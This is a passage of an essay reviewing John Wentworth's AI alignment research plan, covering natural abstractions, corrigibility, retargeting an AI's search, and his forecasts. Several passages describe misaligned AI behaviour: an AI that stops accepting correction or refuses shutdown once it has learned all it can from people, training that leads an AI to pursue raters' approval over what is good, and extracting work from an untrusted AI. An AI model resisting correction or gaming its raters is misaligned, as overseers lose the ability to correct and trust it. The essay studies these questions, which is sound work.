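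Foré was responding to *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a post arguing that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize so well from limited data. He concedes that people rarely train networks in the idealized way.

By 2023 Wentworth was content to leave this line of work to the researchers developing singular learning theory. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he says his best guess is that they have the right conceptual picture. He was less sure about λ itself, because he had not worked with it enough to judge it. He mainly knew that it improves on an older formula that penalizes a model for its number of parameters, and he thought the older formula was a poor approximation to begin with. But that formula failed mostly on models with many parameters, where the new theory is supposed to do best.

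A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* gives a good reason for doubt. The idealized learner in the theory compares every point in parameter space, whereas gradient descent and evolution search only near their current position, so even a very broad solution can be practically impossible for them to reach.

Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until every one is in place. The commenter estimates that a local search would need about e^(1000c) steps to find it, where c depends on the algorithm. If the search can instead build the solution in chunks that each reduce the error, and the largest chunk has 50 parts, it needs about e^(50c). If c were 0.1, the first search would take roughly 10⁴³ steps and the second about 150. The commenter hadn't worked out the mathematics properly, but some known problems do give no credit for a partial solution. One is learning whether a hidden subset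 of a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, where a partly correct guess about the subset is no better than a wrong one.

So what a network learns depends on the path it takes during training, as well as on the breadth of the solution it reaches. This is awkward for Wentworth because he needs different minds to end up with the same concepts. Two networks that start in different places might build different early chunks and then build everything else on them. Both could still learn natural abstractions if those are the easiest chunks to find from any starting point, but a theorem about breadth alone wouldn't show that they are.

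### Joining the mind to the world

In 2023 Wentworth hoped that work on natural abstractions and internal structure would combine into a "grand theorem". It would show that certain structures inside any system under selection pressure tend to match natural abstractions in its environment. For example, if a brain and a neural network both have structures that match the same trees, people can use the trees to translate between those structures.

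The theorem would also give Wentworth something like his thermometer of abstraction. A researcher could train a network on an environment and use the structures the theorem identifies to determine which things in the environment count as natural objects. Wentworth thinks this could do for philosophy what good measuring tools have done for other fields.

Nobody has precisely stated or proved this theorem yet. By the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell were also pursuing the mind-first approach. This involves training networks with different designs on images or video of physical systems, and looking for common patterns in how they represent their inputs. Ideally, the researchers would learn how networks store concepts before knowing which concepts are there. They could then use the networks to discover the natural abstractions without first finishing a theory of abstraction.

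The pair say they understand this side less well than the physical side. They have hopes for a condition requiring two routes to an answer to agree. For example, a network might predict a scene in full detail and then summarize it, or summarize it first and then predict the summary. They report that applying this sort of condition to neural networks gives surprising approximate solutions, including ones where only a few neurons are active at a time. But they don't think it answers the main question of how the structure of the world gets into the network.

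### Who chooses the units of meaning?

Any attempt to read a network must start with an idea of which parts carry meaning. Researchers have tried individual neurons, directions in the space of neuron activity, and simple components of the tables of weights that connect neurons. Wentworth objects that in each case a person has picked something easy to measure and declared it the natural unit. He calls this choosing the ontology, which he says people don't get to do.

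He compares it to a manager who splits a project between two teams before looking for the natural divisions in the work. One team builds a machine that shakes the office, and nobody warns the other team because the manager only told the two teams to coordinate on floor space.

On this view, a neuron may seem to have several unrelated meanings because the researcher has divided the network into the wrong parts, rather than because the network is disorganized. Wentworth makes a similar point about someone who models a network as a decision tree, needs an enormous tree, and concludes that the network is hopelessly complicated.

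In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth explains why he expects networks to have natural divisions. As a student he thought evolved organisms would be too messy to understand, but a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon changed his mind. Mutations can easily make almost any gene-regulating protein control another, yet the control networks in real cells don't look random. In the early days of deep learning, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah expected to find structure in neural networks, which most people assumed were an inscrutable mess. His pictures of what individual neurons do surprised many people.

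Olah's pictures are also slight evidence against Wentworth's view. Wentworth says people chose units such as neurons because they were easy to measure, but Olah learned something from them without a theory of abstraction. Still, a neuron with an understandable function isn't the same as a concept. The concept of a tree might involve thousands of neurons, each doing one small thing, and a researcher would still have to work out which ones belong together.

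Wentworth accepts approximation, so he doesn't need the units to be perfectly clean. If a measure of what people want is off by at most ε everywhere, the option that scores best on it is within 2ε of the best one available. He worries instead about a measure that works in familiar cases and fails completely in others. In an old story, a Soviet factory judged on the number of nails it made turned out useless tiny ones. To meet his standard, researchers would have to show that neurons keep the same function in unusual situations, especially when something is optimizing against the measurement.

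### From human values to corrigibility

Once people can read an AI's concepts, they still have to choose one as its goal. In 2021 Wentworth chose human values, because that would give the best outcome. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* he kept them as the main long-term target, but decided that the target for early AGI should depend on which candidates turn out to be natural concepts for the AI. The candidates include human values, corrigibility, doing what people mean, and imitating people.

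Wentworth had mostly ignored corrigibility until then, for three reasons. The lists of properties that people wanted from a corrigible AI seemed miscellaneous to him. MIRI had found corrigibility incompatible with maximizing expected utility. An AI with human values would be somewhat corrigible anyway, because people want to be able to correct their AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, reversed this last argument in a conversation. If human values include corrigibility, anyone who wants to specify human values must also solve the mathematical problems of corrigibility. This is what Wentworth took from the conversation, and he notes that Yudkowsky may have meant something else.

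This led Wentworth to reread MIRI's results, which he found unimpressive. He thought people had tried a few hacks that didn't work and had found only one real barrier. An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to accept their corrections, because it can learn from them, but it loses that reason once it has learned everything it can from people. Wentworth thinks this mostly shows that the researchers assumed the wrong kind of goal.

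Selection theorems are relevant here because, as DragonGod observes, the conflict between corrigibility and maximizing utility rests on the coherence theorems. If those theorems assume too much about real agents, the conflict may be less serious than it looks. But an agent that the theorems don't apply to isn't necessarily corrigible. The firm with two owners, for example, has no single utility function, and either owner might still refuse to let anyone shut it down.

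Wentworth also came across an argument from Yudkowsky that corrigibility might have a simple core. An AI or alien that builds an AI, and knows it may make mistakes, would want to be able to correct its creation. If these builders would all want roughly the same thing, corrigibility may depend much less than human values do on the details of human psychology. Wentworth was persuaded only that corrigibility might be a natural concept. In 2023 he listed the search for a suitable goal structure as one of the few parts of his plan that other people could usefully work on separately.

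### Retargeting the search

In principle, Wentworth could leave the AI's goal to ordinary training. If the AI already has the right concepts, rewarding good behavior might be enough to make it pursue them. He gives this roughly a 10% chance of working. But people who rate an AI's answers make predictable mistakes, so "what the raters will approve of" predicts the ratings better than "what is good" does. Training could therefore make the AI pursue the raters' approval even if it has the concept of what is good.

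Retargeting the search doesn't depend on raters, because people write the goal into the AI directly. It does require the AI to have a problem-solving process that takes a goal as an input, a bit like a satnav that can plan a route to any destination.

Redirecting an AI's search requires several assumptions. The AI must have a general search process, and its goal must be separate enough from the rest of the AI to replace. The new target must exist among the AI's concepts, and people must identify it correctly. Most of the AI's skill must also survive the change. If that skill consists largely of shortcuts that suit the old goal, they will be wrong for the new one. In 2022 Wentworth called these assumptions relatively strong. In 2023 he added that if general search turns out not to be common in trained systems, the theory should still lead to much better interpretability.

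The commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* who doubted that an AI would share concepts like love and humor also worried that its values would develop differently. What people come to value as they learn and reflect may depend on how human minds are built, so an AI with a different design could start with the same values and end up with different ones. Its makers would then have to point it at something like "what people would want if they thought about it for long enough", which may not be a concept an AI learns by itself. Another commenter replied that building an AI more like a human brain would help it to have the right concepts but would not help anyone point it at them.

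Another commenter thought the whole idea was close to nonsense, because a mind's values are spread across its habits, drives, principles and memories. On this view, giving a mind precise new values is about as hard as writing a new mind from scratch.

Somebody answered that they can ask what they would do if they had completely different goals, and the plans they come up with aren't much worse than their real ones. So their ability to plan must be fairly independent of their goals, at least for a short time. General problem-solvers also break problems into subproblems, and the same machinery has to handle whichever subproblem comes up, so it constantly redirects itself. Someone with access to that process might be able to feed it a problem of their own.

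The critic accepted this for about ten minutes of work, but not for a lifetime. They imagined a clever person alone on an island for 50 years with plenty of supplies, and asked what small change to the person's brain would keep them working on one number theory problem. The person would eventually wonder why they were doing it. An editor could try to remove that question, but good mathematicians need to keep asking which questions are worth their time. False memories of a promised reward might work, but probably only if a real reward would, in which case offering one would be simpler. After a few hours' thought, the critic became slightly more optimistic about well-defined research problems, as long as the person could waste most of their effort.

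The subproblem argument shows that capable minds contain something that can be redirected. But a mind normally works on a subproblem only while solving it serves a larger goal, and Wentworth needs to replace that larger goal.

The island may be too hard a test for some uses of AI. People can copy an AI, give it one problem, and reset it before it has time to reason about why it was given that problem. Ten minutes of redirected effort, repeated a million times, could be very useful, and might even be enough to get good alignment research out of an AI that nobody trusts. It would not be enough for an AI that acts on its own for years and keeps learning, because the new goal would have to survive everything the AI later works out about itself.

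## The forecasts and practical tests, year by year

Wentworth gave odds and dates in three of the five posts, or in the comments under them. He gave none for AGI in 2023 or 2025.

| Post | Chance the plan works in time | Time until AGI | State of the field | Results that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Better than 50% | Median 10–15 years | Shared paradigm in about 5 years | |
| 2022 | Slightly better than in 2021 | 20–30% on about 5 years, median longer (in a comment) | 40% chance of converging on decoding neural networks within 1–2 years | Theory faster than expected, practice slightly slower |
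| 2023 | | | | Natural latents |
| 2024 | Below 50% | About 10 years, or 2–3 years to criticality | Hope of a shared paradigm largely gone | Image editor failed, some new theory |
| 2025 | | | | Search for the next piece of the theory |

A paradigm here is a shared set of questions and tools. Wentworth uses "criticality" to mean the point at which AI can autonomously improve itself in more than narrow ways.

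Wentworth's odds in *The Plan* allowed for things going wrong. A year later he revealed that his private estimate for the whole plan, based on his own rate of progress, had been eight years. He expected to spend about three on the core concepts and five on making them work in practice, with some overlap. If AGI was 10 to 15 years away, that left two to seven years to spare. At the end of 2022 he thought he was on schedule or slightly ahead.

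### The practical tests

He had already missed one deadline by then. In 2021 he hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions ready to demonstrate by mid-2022, so that engineers could apply them to neural networks while he worked on other things. But he spent much of 2022 training people and going to conferences, and he didn't produce the algorithms.

Wentworth did run two experiments that year. One used the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. Recognizable objects appear in it, such as "gliders" that crawl across the grid, so it seems a fair place to test a method for finding objects. Wentworth and another researcher, Jeffery Andrade, both tried to calculate the game's natural abstractions and basically failed.

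The other experiment used a small network that generates images like those in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Wentworth looked for what he called "local" natural abstractions and reported that the method worked quite well. Two years later he explained that the standard for success had been low, since the method only had to move something in the picture in some natural way.

Wentworth learned more from an older failure, which he describes in *The Plan − 2023 Version*. He took equations for how *E. coli* steers toward food and searched them for a very simple kind of hidden probability model, in which one cause explains several otherwise independent observations. The search only required solving linear equations, which is easy, but the answer was extremely unstable because too many different models fitted. He concluded that his definition had left out conditions that people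 rely on without noticing. One possible condition is that the variables in a creature's model should correspond to things in its surroundings.

The biggest test was an image editor. Wentworth wanted a product because users would tell him whether the theory worked. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, a published dialogue between them, the evaluator of a grant application recalls that Wentworth raised the idea when applying. From late 2023 he and Lorell spent three to four months trying to let people edit the natural latents inside a standard image-generating network. If natural latents match human concepts, changing one should feel like changing a thing in the picture. They wanted, for example, to move one person's head in an image.

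They took the easiest and crudest option at every step. They hoped this might work, or that they would at least learn why it didn't, but neither happened. The editor did about as well as the experiment on digits, which was nowhere near good enough for a product, and they now call the project a pretty major mistake.

The result is weak evidence for or against the theory, because the experiment relied on shortcuts. We can't tell from it whether natural latents are the wrong description of what a network represents or the shortcuts spoiled the test of a sound idea.

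The pair also spent several weeks on fluid mechanics. To simulate a fluid without too much computation, somebody has to decide which summary quantities matter at each scale and write code for each scale by hand. Software that found those quantities by itself could make today's simulators obsolete. It would also be a clearer test than an image editor, because anyone could compare its accuracy and computing needs with those of existing software. The work has produced nothing notable so far. At the end of 2024 they were working on another image-generator project, which *The Plan − 2025 Update* does not mention.

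In 2022 Wentworth warned that fast progress in theory combined with slow progress in practice can be a sign that a theory is losing touch with reality. When a reader reminded him of this two years later, he replied that the practical side had been about as hard as he expected. He worried more about the opposite mistake, where researchers learn something about today's networks that stops being relevant when the designs change. For example, a reasoning model that in effect simulates a society talking to itself may relate its words to the world quite differently from an ordinary language model.

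Another reader thought the pair should look to artificial life and computational biology before building products, because researchers in those fields had already worked on similar questions. Wentworth answered that the fields have very little theory to test. He made a partial exception for Uri Alon's work on biological circuits, but considered most of its details too narrow for his purposes.

Wentworth's worry about changing designs is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the theory has been of so little use on today's networks. In five years of posts, the digits are the closest thing to a practical success.

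### Image networks or language models?

Both network experiments used image generators, and Wentworth thinks other interpretability researchers should mostly use them too. He considers the field's focus on language models a mistake.

His reason is that he cares about physical things, such as people and dogs. A researcher who studies a language model may find a statistical pattern connecting the words "human" and "dog", but it is hard to work out how that pattern relates to actual humans and dogs. An image generator starts from pixels, so a researcher has to learn how simpler patterns build up into a dog before reaching anything like one. The relationships they then find are more directly about the physical world, such as where a dog is likely to be standing relative to a person.

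One commenter replied that this shouldn't matter yet, because interpretability researchers are still asking basic questions, such as when networks become modular. The commenter argued that the answers are probably much the same whatever the network was trained on, since text and pictures both carry plenty of the world's structure. Wentworth thinks the questions are so basic partly because of the focus on language models. He sees the main barrier as connecting structures inside a network to the things outside it that they represent, and he expects this to be much easier with images.

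Other commenters thought the opposite, because a picture is a messy grid of colors that depends on the lighting and the camera angle, while in a sentence like "that is a chair" the hard part is already done. Wentworth agreed that text has already been through a lot of processing, but he most wants to understand that processing.

Commenters also disagreed about how model size affects interpretability work. One had heard that interpretability techniques often work better on larger and smarter language models. Another would weakly bet that larger models are harder to interpret. A third compared the problem to designing climbing equipment, saying that it makes sense to test equipment meant for big cliffs on big cliffs, even if nobody reaches the top.

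Wentworth's choice seems right for learning how a network gets from raw input to objects. But his plan also needs an AI's concept of what people want, or of corrigibility, and pictures contain very little about either. At some point he will have to work on networks that learned from text.

### The shared paradigm

Wentworth's optimism in 2021 relied heavily on other people. He expected that within about five years, alignment researchers would go from not knowing which questions to ask to having a general roadmap and a set of tools. At the very least, he expected to have a workable paradigm himself, even if no one else adopted it.

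In 2022 Wentworth thought the paradigm was becoming clear. Theorists were working on the problem of abstraction, and interpretability researchers seemed to be approaching the same problem through experiments. He gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would be working primarily on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

By December 2024, Wentworth had given up the hope. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he calls it "basically dead" and accuses most of the field of streetlighting, a term from an old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because that's where the light is.

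He uses two imaginary newcomers to explain how this could happen. Alice tries to find a way to get an AI to reveal what it knows. After a few months she realizes she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob studies debate, a method in which AIs argue against each other to help a person judge the answer, and he gets some small results. He stays, and funders keep paying him. It is very hard to measure whether Bob is making human survival more likely, but anybody can see that he is producing something.

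AI companies may select ideas in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to build AGI first will tend to favor the safety expert whose views are easiest to reconcile with racing. Wentworth also thinks that many researchers notice the hard part of a problem, see no way to start, and return to something easier before thinking seriously about the hard part.

He blames the current situation mainly on student clubs in effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with limited resources, because they bring in fairly typical science undergraduates. He proposes instead recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, and would like them to have a community mostly separate from the existing field. He saw the beginnings of one at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

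In the post, Wentworth takes it as given that most researchers are working on the wrong things, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He acknowledges that his story about Alice and Bob works just as well if the easy problems are the right ones. One later reviewer argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible, because people should put more effort into problems they can make progress on. Even an organizer of ILIAD thought his dismissal went too far, and defended research on debate and on delegating the supervision of AI. Another reviewer had reservations about his framing but found the parts about recruitment and avoiding hard problems insightful.

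One commenter made the same accusation against theorists, whose streetlight may be elegant mathematics about toy models. Physicists do well on hard problems partly because experiments let them rule out theories, and string theory shows how long they can argue without them. This is awkward for Wentworth because a theorem is a visible result, so it can keep a researcher going for years, just as Bob's small successes can.

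The five years are up this month, and the forecast about the field was wrong. The *TASTE* experiment showed that experienced safety researchers don't even agree much about which work is promising. The forecast of convergence on decoding networks also failed, though Wentworth had given it only a 40% chance.

He came closer with his own framework, natural latents, which has given him and Lorell workable definitions, theorems with explicit error bounds and a list of specific open problems. Outsiders have learned the mathematics well enough to find a mistake in it. But the paradigm he described in 2021 was supposed to let people reliably answer questions about a trained network, such as whether it has a concept of a tree. Nobody can do that with natural latents yet, so by that standard he doesn't have a workable paradigm either.

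### The eight-year schedule

Without a shared paradigm, Wentworth and Lorell had to plan on doing more of the work themselves. In 2024 they estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel on track. Wentworth thought this was possible because, by his estimate, working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. He was most hopeful about another gain of that size if they could get regular feedback from practice, which the image editor had not provided.

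A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* thought even this was too optimistic. They did not see much progress relative to how close the pair seemed to think they were, and asked for evidence that natural latents would help anyone point an AI at a goal. Another commenter agreed, though the first admitted to not having followed the work in detail since the summer of 2024.

Wentworth's own schedule supports the criticism. He allowed three years for the core concepts, which would have ended in December 2024. A year after that, he and Lorell were still looking for the next piece of the theory. The full eight years last until the end of 2029, so the plan as a whole isn't late yet. But they now have three years left for the rest of the theory and nearly all of the practical work, and he originally expected the practical work alone to take five years.

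### The AI winter and criticality

How much a delay matters depends on when AGI arrives. Wentworth discussed when he expected it in a comment under the 2022 post. Around 2014 or 2015, he had told a professor that the excitement about deep learning would fade, as earlier waves of AI enthusiasm had. Before that happened, researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. In 2022 he guessed that one more advance of that size would bring AI to human level. He gave a 20–30% chance that AGI would arrive in about five years, by late 2027, and said he would expect a longer wait if the next couple of years passed without such an advance.

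OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At the end of 2024, Wentworth's best guess was that they and their immediate successors would not reach criticality and that people were far too excited about them. In that case, he thought AGI was about ten years away and another AI winter, a slump in interest and funding, was likely within about a year. If he was wrong, he thought criticality was probably two to three years away.

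The winter didn't come, though *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes growing doubts about short timelines in 2025. But in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict that AI would soon be improving itself rapidly.

Investment also continued. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had about $410 billion of capital spending in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026) and plan up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree" (October 2026). AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, but that was nearly two years after the forecast, and the technology was still advancing quickly. 80,000 Hours' July podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists rapid growth in AI revenue and a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI among the year's evidence.

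Wentworth predicted a winter only if the excitement was overblown, so the absence of a winter doesn't prove him wrong, but it does make it less likely that the excitement was overblown. Suppose someone had started with a 60% chance that it was overblown, a 70% chance of a winter if it was, and no chance of one otherwise. With no winter, the 60% should fall to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.40), or about 31%. These numbers are made up, but anyone who shared his expectations should have lowered their estimate.

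The shorter scenario is still possible, because two to three years after the 2024 post falls between now and the end of 2027. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That is a large change in six months, though it isn't criticality. People were still supervising Claude, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

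The 80,000 Hours episode from July offers evidence on the other side, reporting that models still struggle with complicated real-world work. Its examples include a real cafe and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. This weakness may not delay criticality much if improving AI mostly means running experiments and reading the scores, but it could delay it for years if the hard part is judging which research is worth doing.

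Wentworth did not update his timelines in the 2025 post. A commenter asked about them and suggested that criticality might be about five years away, between Wentworth's two scenarios. Wentworth had not replied by June 2026. If the commenter is right, criticality would come around the end of 2030, a year after the eight-year schedule ends.
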